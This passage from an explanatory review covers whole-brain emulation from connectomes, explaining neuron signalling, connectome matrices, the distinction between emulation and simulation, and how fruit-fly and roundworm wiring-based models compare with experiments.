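# Whole-brain emulation from connectomes: how feasible it is and what limits it

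## Brains, wiring diagrams and what it means to emulate them

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the activity inside that brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out the usual version of the plan, which is to scan a brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. The roadmap came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, and the field still uses much of its vocabulary. Neuroscientists would like an emulated brain so that they could run any experiment they chose on it, and some supporters hope to copy human minds.

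In 2008 the only animal with a complete wiring diagram was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, whose diagram dates from 1986. Biologists have since mapped the whole brain of the adult fruit fly. Yet in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons judged in 2025 that no existing model of any brain, including the worm's, was fully biologically accurate. A wiring diagram records structure, so its value for emulation depends on how much of a brain's activity researchers can work out from that structure.

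### Neurons and their signals

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. A typical neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along a longer fibre, the axon. Like other cells, it keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Pumps maintain different concentrations of ions (charged atoms) inside and outside the cell, and the inside of a resting neuron is usually some tens of millivolts below the outside. Proteins called ion channels form pores in the membrane that let particular ions through, which raises or lowers the voltage.

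In many neurons, a large enough rise in voltage sets off a spike, also called an action potential. The rise opens channels that push the voltage higher still, and the whole swing lasts a few thousandths of a second. Spikes are all-or-nothing and travel down the axon at full size, so the information lies in how many a neuron fires and when. Other neurons use graded signals, in which the output rises and falls smoothly with the voltage. The worm relies heavily on graded signals. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), probably only a few of its 300 or so neurons spike. Its motor neurons appear to lack the sodium channels that an ordinary spike needs, though some other cells fire all-or-nothing pulses carried by calcium.

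Most communication between neurons happens at chemical synapses. The sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter into a narrow gap when a signal reaches its end. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and changes the flow of ions there. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more active, and inhibitory synapses make it less active. The effect depends on the receptor as well as the transmitter. Glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter in mammals, but models of the fly brain treat it as inhibitory. Neuroscientists call the strength and sign of one neuron's effect on another the synaptic weight. Neurons can also connect through gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass between two cells, usually in both directions, without a transmitter.

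### The connectome

*The Human Connectome* (Sporns, Tononi and Kötter, 2005) proposed the word "connectome" for the connection matrix of the human brain, and biologists now use it for any nervous system. *The wiring diagram of an entire animal* (Winsor and Katz, 2025) compares the connectome, which maps all the connections between an organism's neurons, to the genome, which is all of its genetic information.

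In its simplest form, the connectome is a matrix, A, a table of numbers with one row and one column for every neuron. The entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. If the entry in row 3 and column 7 is 12, neuron 7 makes twelve synapses onto neuron 3. The entry in row 7 and column 3 is the number of synapses from neuron 3 to neuron 7, which is often different. Adding up a row gives the number of synapses a neuron receives from the others, and adding up a column gives the number it makes onto them. Gap junctions need a separate matrix because they don't have a sender and receiver in the same sense.

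The worm's matrix has about 90,000 entries. FlyWire, the project behind the map of a female fly's brain, lists 139,255 neurons, so the fly's matrix has about 19 billion entries. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of pairs of fly neurons form synapses, so nearly all of the entries are zero. These zeros are informative because they rule out most of the direct influences that a model would otherwise have to consider.

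Making such a map destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick, and image every section. They have mostly had to use electron microscopes because a conventional light microscope can at best separate details 200 to 300 nanometres apart (*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*), and the thinnest axons measure about 50 nanometres or less. Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume, traces each neuron from one section to the next, and marks the synapses.

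The tracing software makes two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into fragments, leaving some of its synapses attached to no known cell. A merge fuses two neurons and gives the combined cell connections that neither had alone. Both errors put wrong numbers into A. People therefore proofread the tracing, which is by far the most laborious step and affects the cost of mapping anything larger than a fly.

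*Fish1*, a dataset released in 2025, covers the brain and the front of the spinal cord of one seven-day-old zebrafish larva, with about 30 million synapses. Harvard University, whose laboratories released it with Google, reports an image resolution of 4 × 4 × 30 nanometres and 187,053 cell bodies. The team also labelled cells genetically and imaged the same fish with a light microscope, which let them mark 26,915 neurons as excitatory and 14,510 as inhibitory. These labels matter because A contains synapse counts but doesn't show whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. For flies, software has assigned most neurons a likely transmitter.

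An electron-microscope connectome thus records which neurons exist, what shape they have, where they touch, and how many synapses lie at each contact, along with the visible size of those synapses. It leaves out, wholly or in large part:

- how strong each synapse is, and which receptors it uses
- which ion channels each neuron has, and so how it responds to its inputs
- many of the gap junctions
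- signals that diffuse between neurons without crossing a synapse
- the rules by which synapses change with experience
- the activity that was under way when the animal died

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) include further chemical quantities in a neural network's state, such as ion concentrations and patterns of phosphorylation, the attachment of small chemical tags that alter how proteins work.

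### Five nervous systems

Most work on emulation concerns five species. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the zebrafish synapses, which come from *Fish1*.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses, plus 2,000 junctions with muscle and 600 gap junctions | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
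| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 30 million (brain and front of spinal cord) | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | over 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse, adult | 63–70 million | no whole-brain count; about 520 million in 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion (estimates) | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ |

Several of these numbers depend on what counts as part of the brain. The cell-body count for the larva in *Fish1* is higher than the table's neuron count because it includes the spinal cord and ganglia. The fly figure covers only the brain. A newer map, presented by Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*, also covers the rest of the central nervous system, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts its total at 166,000 neurons. The table gives no synapse total for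 the mouse because the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre. If the whole brain had the same synapse density as that piece of cortex, it would have over 200 billion synapses, but density varies between regions, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A fly has over 450 times as many neurons as a worm, a mouse about 500 times as many as a fly, and a human more than 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

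### Emulation and simulation

In the literature on whole-brain emulation, an emulation matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation can match them by any means. People often use "simulation" more loosely, for any running model of neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction formally. Let a brain have a state x(t), which changes from one moment to the next under some dynamics f and the inputs I, and let its outputs O depend on its state through a function g:

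x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, dynamics F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's dynamics f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The second condition excludes models in which G produces the right outputs even though the internal dynamics differ from the brain's.

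Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. A chaotic system magnifies tiny differences in its starting state, so even an excellent copy drifts away from the original, and a network of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy could then behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved.

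Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write convincingly in the diarist's style, and with the diarist's opinions, on the subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to identify the brain that produced it, because very many different brains could have written the same pages. More training on the same text would therefore improve the imitation of the diary but would not reveal what the diarist remembers.

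The example is an extreme one, since nothing in a language model corresponds to the author's neurons. Models of real brains fall in between, with measured wiring and guessed physiology. To say where emulation begins, Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation". Such a model must

- follow an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses
- include about 90% of the brain's neurons
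- distinguish a variety of cell types
- represent each neuron by at least a point neuron, a model that ignores the cell's shape (the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, is the usual choice)
- run at the time scale of spikes

The 90% figure is a convention. On the website for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) instead ask for 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

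A model can meet all of these conditions and still be badly wrong, for example if it has the right synapse between every pair of neurons but the wrong strength for each. Zanichelli and colleagues use the criteria only to decide whether a model is a candidate, and say that its faithfulness must be measured separately by comparing its predictions with a living brain. A model can also meet the conditions without being able to learn. For what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, Schons also requires the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several electrical compartments, interacting neuromodulators (substances that change how neurons or synapses respond) and a virtual body. Two people can therefore agree about what a model does but disagree about whether it is an emulation.

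### Copying the parts without understanding the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom argue early in the roadmap that emulating a brain requires a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or how intelligence comes out of it. The case for emulation as an engineering project rests on this premise. If synchronised oscillations turn out to matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if the modeller never considered them. Similarly, a program that emulates an old games console copies the states of its processor and memory, and the programmer need not understand the games.

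The analogy is weak in one respect, as Sandberg and Bostrom partly concede. Someone writing a console emulator knows that the stored bits and the operations on them matter and that the voltages can be ignored. Nobody has such a specification for the brain, so emulating it requires some theory to decide what to measure and some knowledge of higher-level behaviour to tell whether the result works. The premise still reduces the amount of understanding required, perhaps greatly, and shifts the focus of that understanding to the brain's parts.

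The roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, adapted from a list by John Fiala, a workshop participant. Level 1 represents the brain as abstract modules that process information, level 2 as connected regions, and level 3 as populations of neurons with averaged activity. Level 4 represents individual spiking neurons. Level 5 adds the electrical detail of the membrane, such as ion channels and currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, their states and their arrangement in the cell. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions. At higher-numbered levels, the modeller needs less theory about what each element does, but much more computing power and data.

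Emulation is practical only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above a certain level its behaviour is not sensitive to the details below. For example, one can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, because the two processes run on very different scales. Turbulent fluids have no such gap, so one cannot predict their large-scale flow without modelling the small eddies. If brains resembled turbulence at every level, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible, according to their roadmap.

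Whether there is a gap, and where it lies, is an empirical question. One early finding is that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. This counts against the coarsest levels, because a model that averages over groups of neurons may lose something that affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how much detail each neuron needs. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. These were the opinions of a small group of interested experts, and experiments have not yet settled the question. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They propose to find out by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the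 same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies.

The roadmap lists several assumptions besides scale separation. Brain activity must be computable, at least in every respect that affects behaviour. Scientists must be able to model the parts accurately at the chosen level, and a practical computer must be able to run the resulting model. Finally, it must be enough to model the brain and only part of the body.

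### A typical brain or a particular one

"Emulating a fly" can mean two things. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, from an individual emulation, which reproduces a particular brain. An individual emulation's activity should resemble that brain's more than any other's, and it should retain most of the original's memories and skills. For an animal, they suggest, someone who knew the original should be able to recognise the emulation.

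To model a typical brain of a species, researchers can pool data from many animals. The worm's 1986 connectome is a composite of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A model of a typical worm can still work if these differences have little effect on the behaviour that worms share. Results from zebrafish suggest that at least some circuits work this way. One group built a simple model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons from the wiring of a single larva, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons track eye position in recordings from 20 other larvae.

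If anything, that success shows how much a model can get right without capturing individual differences, so it is not evidence that a model can reproduce a particular animal. Flies with identical genes still differ, for instance in a preference for turning left or right that lasts for days, and a model of one fly would have to reproduce that fly's preference. Pooling data from many flies would average that preference out. The wiring, the synaptic strengths and the recordings used to check the model must therefore all come from the same animal. Mapping the wiring kills the animal, so researchers have to record its activity first. Such matched datasets are still exceptionally rare.

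The requirement is stricter if an emulation must preserve a particular brain's memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares reading out the state of a particular brain to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network. Neither the network's general design nor the weights of another copy that learned different things can substitute for those weights. Participants in the 2007 workshop disagreed about how much detail this takes. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one brain requires at least spiking neurons with their synaptic states, while others thought it also requires the electrical properties of the membrane.

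## What the fruit fly's wiring diagram predicts

Neuroscientists can test the predictions of a model built from the fly's connectome by switching single types of neuron on or off in a living fly and watching what it does. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues described the best-known model of this kind in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). The model covers 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire map and gives them all the same electrical properties. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

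### From a matrix to a running model

The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Neuron i has a voltage v_i and an input variable g_i, which change between spikes according to two equations:

dv_i/dt = (V_rest − v_i + g_i) / T_m

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

The first equation pulls the voltage towards V_rest + g_i, so without input the voltage leaks back to rest. The second makes the input fade. When neuron j spikes, g_i jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by the weight of the connection:

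w_ij = s_j × A_ij × 0.275 mV

A_ij is the synapse count from the connectome matrix. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. When a neuron reaches the threshold, it spikes, clears its input, and returns to its resting voltage, where it stays for 2.2 milliseconds.

Every neuron in the model rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV, with a membrane time constant of 20 ms and a synaptic time constant of 5 ms. Shiu and colleagues took these values from earlier models and recordings of fly neurons. They treated neurons as inhibitory if the software predicted that they release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. The only free parameter was the strength of each synapse, 0.275 mV. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made one feeding motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

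Suppose that neuron 1 is excitatory and makes 100 synapses onto neuron 3, while neuron 2 is inhibitory and makes 50 synapses onto neuron 3. The weights are w_31 = 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV and w_32 = −50 × 0.275 = −13.75 mV. The voltage of neuron 3 never changes by the full weight, because the input fades faster than the membrane responds. For a single spike that reaches a resting neuron at time 0, the solution of the two equations (with t in milliseconds) is

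v(t) − V_rest = (w/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.157 times the weight. Four cases follow:

- One spike from neuron 1 raises neuron 3 by 4.3 mV, to −47.7 mV, and neuron 3 stays silent.
- If a second spike from neuron 1 arrives 5 milliseconds after the first, neuron 3 reaches −45 mV about 3 milliseconds later and fires.
- If a spike from neuron 2 arrives together with that second spike, neuron 3 peaks at −45.7 mV and stays silent.
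- A spike from neuron 2 alone lowers neuron 3 to −54.2 mV, which changes nobody's firing.

By the same formula, a lone spike can fire a resting neuron only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses. Most signals in the model therefore spread only when several inputs arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. All of the model's neurons are silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them, so an inhibitory neuron has no visible effect unless something else is already exciting its target.

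### Taste and touch

Shiu and colleagues made selected sensory neurons fire at random times at a set average rate, ran the network for one simulated second, and repeated this 30 times. They began with feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed mouthpart it eats with. The FlyWire map includes both the taste neurons and the motor neurons for this movement, so the model contains the whole path from taste to movement.

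The researchers simulated the activation of four groups of taste neurons. Three groups respond to sugar, water and bitter substances respectively, and the fourth, which carries a receptor called Ir94e, responds to low salt among other things. They then tracked MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the true connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 when the weights were shuffled at random.

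Sugar activates MN9 in the model, but this is weak evidence for the model because the team tuned the free parameter to produce this result. The neurons in between are a better test. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them could drive MN9. The model was worse at identifying which neurons are necessary. Flies need five of the ten cell types for a normal response to sugar, but only three of those five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% when silenced in the model.

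For a less selective test, the team activated 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time, using optogenetics, in which light activates neurons that carry an added light-sensitive protein. The model had predicted that 11 of the types would fire MN9, and 10 of those made flies lift the proboscis. It had predicted that the other 95 would do nothing, but 4 of them had an effect.

Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e neurons attract flies to low salt, but in the model they unexpectedly inhibited MN9. The model also predicted that strong bitter input would cancel the response to strong sugar, while strong Ir94e input would not. Both predictions held. When the team activated Ir94e neurons with light, flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a concentrated one, whereas activating the bitter neurons blocked both responses. The team also silenced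 six neurons that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and five of them were.

The second behaviour was grooming. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae make it clean its antennae, through a circuit that biologists had already worked out. Driving 147 of these neurons in the model activated the known members of the circuit. Two subgroups of the touch neurons connect directly to one member, aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. Only the first subgroup strongly excited aBN1 in the model, which one might not expect from the synapse counts alone. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, showed the same result in flies. In the model, the difference arises because the second subgroup also excites inhibitory neurons, but the team has not tested this explanation in flies.

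Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment. The optogenetic screen of 106 cell types inflates this figure, because most of them don't move the proboscis. Predicting "no effect" for all 106 would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) repeats the 91% figure as the "behavior accuracy" of an embodied fly from the company Eon Systems, but Shiu and colleagues measured how often experiments agreed with predictions from a brain model that had no body.

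The accuracy didn't depend much on the free parameter. Raising or lowering it by 30%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, left 85 to 88% of the predictions correct. The signs of the connections, excitatory or inhibitory, mattered more. When glutamate was excitatory in the model, bitter and Ir94e input no longer inhibited feeding, and the rate of false positives in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Glutamate excites neurons at some fly synapses and inhibits them at others, and nobody can yet tell which it does at each synapse across the whole brain.

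Some of the model's errors follow from its simplifications. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits another, Roundup, which excites the motor pathway. In living flies, Phantom probably releases Roundup by inhibiting Scapula, but in the model Scapula is already silent. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. Blocking an enzyme needed to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so the cell probably signals with these small proteins, which can act over longer distances than ordinary transmitters.

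### The same parameters on another fly's map

These results all come from one map, and the team chose the free parameter to suit it. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the same parameters to the brain and nerve cord of a different female, a network of 172,433 neurons. They picked 15 pathways with known roles, wrote down the criteria for success beforehand, and compared each result with that of a randomly rewired network.

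Seven of the 15 passed. Sugar still excited MN9 and bitter still suppressed it, but the response was much weaker, with MN9 firing at about 2 spikes per second when the sugar neurons fired at 200. Water alone no longer drove MN9. Part of the reason may be how software detects synapses, since it found only about a fifth as many output synapses on one class of neuron as in an earlier map. If so, a constant that works for one connectome may need retuning for another.

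Among the pathways that Minnick and colleagues tested onto an identified neuron, all those supplying at least 2% of the neuron's input synapses worked at some level of drive, and none supplying 0.03% or less did. Activity in an escape pathway stopped one step short of the muscle because the map doesn't include gap junctions, which carry much of the signal at that step in a real fly. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand.

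Even some of the passes are doubtful. Two types of steering neuron passed by raising the activity of leg motor neurons on their own side, but in the simulated body that turns the fly the wrong way. A living fly steers partly by shortening its strides on one side, whereas the simulated network is silent at rest and so has no activity to reduce.

### What training adds in the visual system

Shiu's model uses borrowed values and a single constant for everything that the wiring leaves out. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead searched for the missing values by training their model (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). They modelled 64 cell types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. The fly's eye consists of repeating units, and the neurons behind it form matching columns, so the team assembled the wiring of a typical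 column from partial maps and repeated it 721 times. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

Many of these neurons use graded signals, so the model tracks voltages without spikes. Its connectivity stays fixed during training, as do the signs. The strength of a connection is again proportional to the number of synapses, but the constant now depends on the types of the two cells:

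w_ij = s × α(type of j, type of i) × A_ij

All neurons of a type also share a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how quickly they respond. This leaves 734 free parameters, about 600 of them values of α. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million.

To find the 734 values, the team trained the network on film clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small additional network translated the activity into an estimate. Because it received activity from only one instant at a time, it couldn't detect motion by itself, so the connectome-based network had to. The team trained 50 copies from different starting values, without using any recordings of neural activity, and then compared the ten best with measurements from 26 published studies.

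Visual neurons divide into ON cells, which respond more to light getting brighter, and OFF cells, which respond more to it getting darker. The median prediction across the trained models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also identified the fly's main motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells, and correctly predicted that the neurons providing their input have no preference for direction.

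The team repeated the test with models that had the full wiring but random values for the free parameters. These untrained models still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately, but they predicted direction selectivity poorly. The ON and OFF preferences therefore follow largely from which cells excite or inhibit which. To detect direction, a circuit must compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier. The connectome shows which points send signals to a given T4 cell, but not how long each signal takes or how strongly it affects the cell. Training supplied those delays and strengths. In the trained models, fast excitation and delayed inhibition made T4 cells selective for direction, in agreement with recordings from flies.

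Training could find these values only because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Even then, the task didn't determine how every cell type behaved. One subtype of T4 prefers upward motion in real flies, but among the 50 models it preferred upward motion in some, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The models with the upward preference did best on the task, but they beat those with the downward preference by less than 1%. A single recording from a real T4 cell of this subtype would be enough to choose between the three. The wiring was also necessary. Models given only which cell types connect, without the pattern of connections between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly even after training.

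Lappalainen and colleagues think sparse wiring helps, because each missing connection removes a possible solution. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a copy of each network using only its connections and its task, then compared the activity of corresponding neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Sparse wiring may therefore be one reason the fly's visual system is a favourable case.

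Other evidence suggests that the method will work better for some cells and properties than for others. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, recorded visual responses from 91 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from the wiring. The predictions were good for orientation tuning (the angle of edge that a cell prefers) but poor for the size of the receptive field (the area of the visual scene to which a cell responds). Lappalainen's models correctly predicted the receptive fields of the main inputs to T4 and T5, so the disagreement is partly about how far success in one well-studied pathway generalises. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Clandinin compares connectome-based simulation to a pointillist painting, which is recognisable from a distance but reveals little about any single dot.

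### A rhythm for walking

The FlyWire map ends at the neck, but the neurons that move the legs are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) modelled the part of the cord that controls the front legs, using separate maps of a male and a female, in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*. They were looking for a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm from steady input. Biologists had long believed that walking depends on one, but had not identified it in any animal.

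Their main model contains 4,604 neurons and tracks firing rates rather than single spikes. The team handled unknown properties in a third way, by drawing each neuron's threshold, gain, maximum rate and time constant at random from plausible ranges, with new values for every run. A result that appears in most runs probably depends on the wiring rather than on a lucky choice of values.

In the model, the team gave steady input to each of 933 excitatory neurons that descend from the brain, one at a time. Only 37 produced strongly rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons. These included the types DNg100, which was already known to make flies walk, and DNb08, which had no known function. When the researchers activated DNb08 with light in headless flies, the legs made rhythmic searching movements. They also confirmed that stronger stimulation of DNg100 makes headless flies step faster, as the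 model had predicted.

To find the source of the rhythm, the team removed neurons from the model one by one and kept each removal only if the rhythm survived. In 62% of 1,024 attempts on the male map, this left the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). DNg100 excites E1 through 187 synapses, E1 excites E2 through 539, and E2 excites I1 through 71. I1 then inhibits E1 through 531 synapses and E2 through 172, and both fall silent. Without their input, I1 stops firing, and DNg100 can excite E1 again. The delays in this loop set the pace of the rhythm. The circuit also oscillated when the team rebuilt it from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the same arrangement recurs for all six legs.

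The model predicts that silencing E1 and E2 would stop the rhythm, but nobody has yet silenced them in a living fly. The model does have some independent support. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), Sapkal and colleagues traced connections from neurons that control walking and found a five-neuron circuit that shares one neuron with the three-neuron circuit. They also found neurons that could make the left and right legs alternate. The model of Pugliese and colleagues didn't produce that alternation, and it left some important leg muscles inactive. Producing a rhythm is easier than producing a walk, and Pugliese's team acknowledges that its criterion for success was permissive.

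Modellers no longer have to join a brain from one fly to a nerve cord from another. Besides the female map that Minnick and colleagues used, they have the male map, which a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published in *Cell* in September 2026. The male map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Researchers can use such a map to follow a signal within one animal from a sense organ through the brain to a leg muscle's motor neuron.

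### How far the results generalise

In almost all of these tests, researchers predicted the behaviour of some flies from the wiring of others. That works only if the relevant circuits are much the same in every fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault describes fly brains as highly stereotyped, in contrast to the mammalian cortex, where function depends much more on learning. Individual flies differ, but the circuits for tasting sugar or detecting motion seem largely innate. HHMI Janelia also reports that differences between male and female wiring are concentrated in higher brain centres, while the sensory and motor periphery is largely alike. The models have had most of their successes in or near that periphery.

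The successful predictions also involve short paths. A taste signal reaches the proboscis through a few layers of neurons, and the simulations last one second. Errors in the weights have little chance to build up over such a path, and the experimenter supplies the input that starts it. These tests provide little evidence about how well the simulations would predict behaviour that a fly organises over minutes, or activity that continues without a stimulus.

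Over longer periods, a fly's behaviour depends on its internal state. Hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and on some of the neurons they contact, so the same drop of sugar affects a starved fly and a fed one differently. The model of Shiu and colleagues has no variable for hunger or arousal. A modeller can imitate hunger by making the sugar neurons fire faster, but must then set the level of hunger by hand. Activating the descending neuron DNp09 can make a living fly run or freeze, depending on its arousal. The model has fixed properties and no ongoing activity, so nothing in it corresponds to that state.

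These models also cannot learn while they run, because their weights are fixed. Flies store memories of odours in a region called the mushroom body, where each odour activates a small set of neurons called Kenyon cells. If dopamine arrives along with the odour, it weakens the synapses from those cells onto neurons that promote approach, and the fly then avoids the odour. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) added a rule of this kind to Shiu's model. After 30 pairings with simulated punishment, the approach neurons' response to the odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while responses to other odours changed little.

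The wiring made the learning specific to one odour, but only after several manual changes. The model has no pain sensors, so Asis delivered the punishment by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons directly. Unaltered, the model gave nearly the same response to every odour. To make the responses distinct, Asis reversed the sign of 44 neurons' outputs and multiplied the strength of another class of connection by eight. Minnick and colleagues met a similar problem in their map, where any odour activated about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. They had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its strength to make punishment affect the simulated fly's behaviour only when it came with the odour. Asis could not test learning from reward because sugar did not activate the model's reward neurons.

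## Signals the wiring diagram leaves out: the roundworm

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, and a home computer is powerful enough to simulate the worm's 302 neurons. Nobody has built a model that neuroscientists accept as an emulation of the worm. Davy Deng, who works on the problem at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failure of past models is weak evidence for this, because the modellers may have chosen poor values for the neurons and synapses. A more direct test is to activate neurons in living worms and see whether the signals spread as expected from the wiring diagram.

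### Activating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, ran this test on most of the neurons in the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons all carry the light-sensitive protein needed for optogenetics and a glowing indicator for calcium imaging. Coloured markers let the researchers identify each neuron. Every 30 seconds, a laser focused to the size of a single neuron activated one cell, usually chosen at random, for half a second. Meanwhile, a microscope recorded the activity of the others twice a second.

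The team recorded from 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head, by activating one neuron in each pair and observing the other. They judged 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, to be functionally connected, meaning that the second neuron responded reliably when they activated the first. They estimate that about 5% of the 1,310 are false positives. They used a separate test to identify pairs with no functional connection, and a large fraction of pairs passed neither test.

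A functional connection can run through other neurons. If A synapses onto B and B synapses onto C, activating A may activate C, and A and C then count as functionally connected in the atlas. The shortest route through the wiring between two functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

### What the wiring predicted

Because signals can take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues could not simply compare their measurements with synapse counts. They used an existing model of the worm's nervous system instead, with graded signals rather than spikes. The weights came from the average of four connectomes, and the signs from data on which transmitters and receptors each neuron makes. The team injected current into one simulated neuron at a time and noted the largest voltage change, ΔV, in each of the others. They then fitted a straight line through the origin to relate these predictions to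 the measured changes in the indicator's brightness, ΔF/F₀:

ΔF/F₀ = m × ΔV

The usual measure of how well such a line fits is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a measured response, ŷ is the response that the line predicts, and ȳ is the average of all measured responses. An R² of 1 means that every prediction is exact. An R² of 0 means that the predictions are no better than guessing the average for every pair, and a negative R² means that they are worse. Randi and colleagues found an R² below 0.

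R² can be negative even when a model ranks the neurons' responses correctly. Suppose three neurons respond with brightness changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model predicts voltage changes of 0, 1 and 5 units. The best-fitting line through the origin predicts brightness changes of 0, 0.09 and 0.44, which gives an R² of about −3.3. R² is this low because the line predicts almost no change for the first two neurons, which clearly respond.

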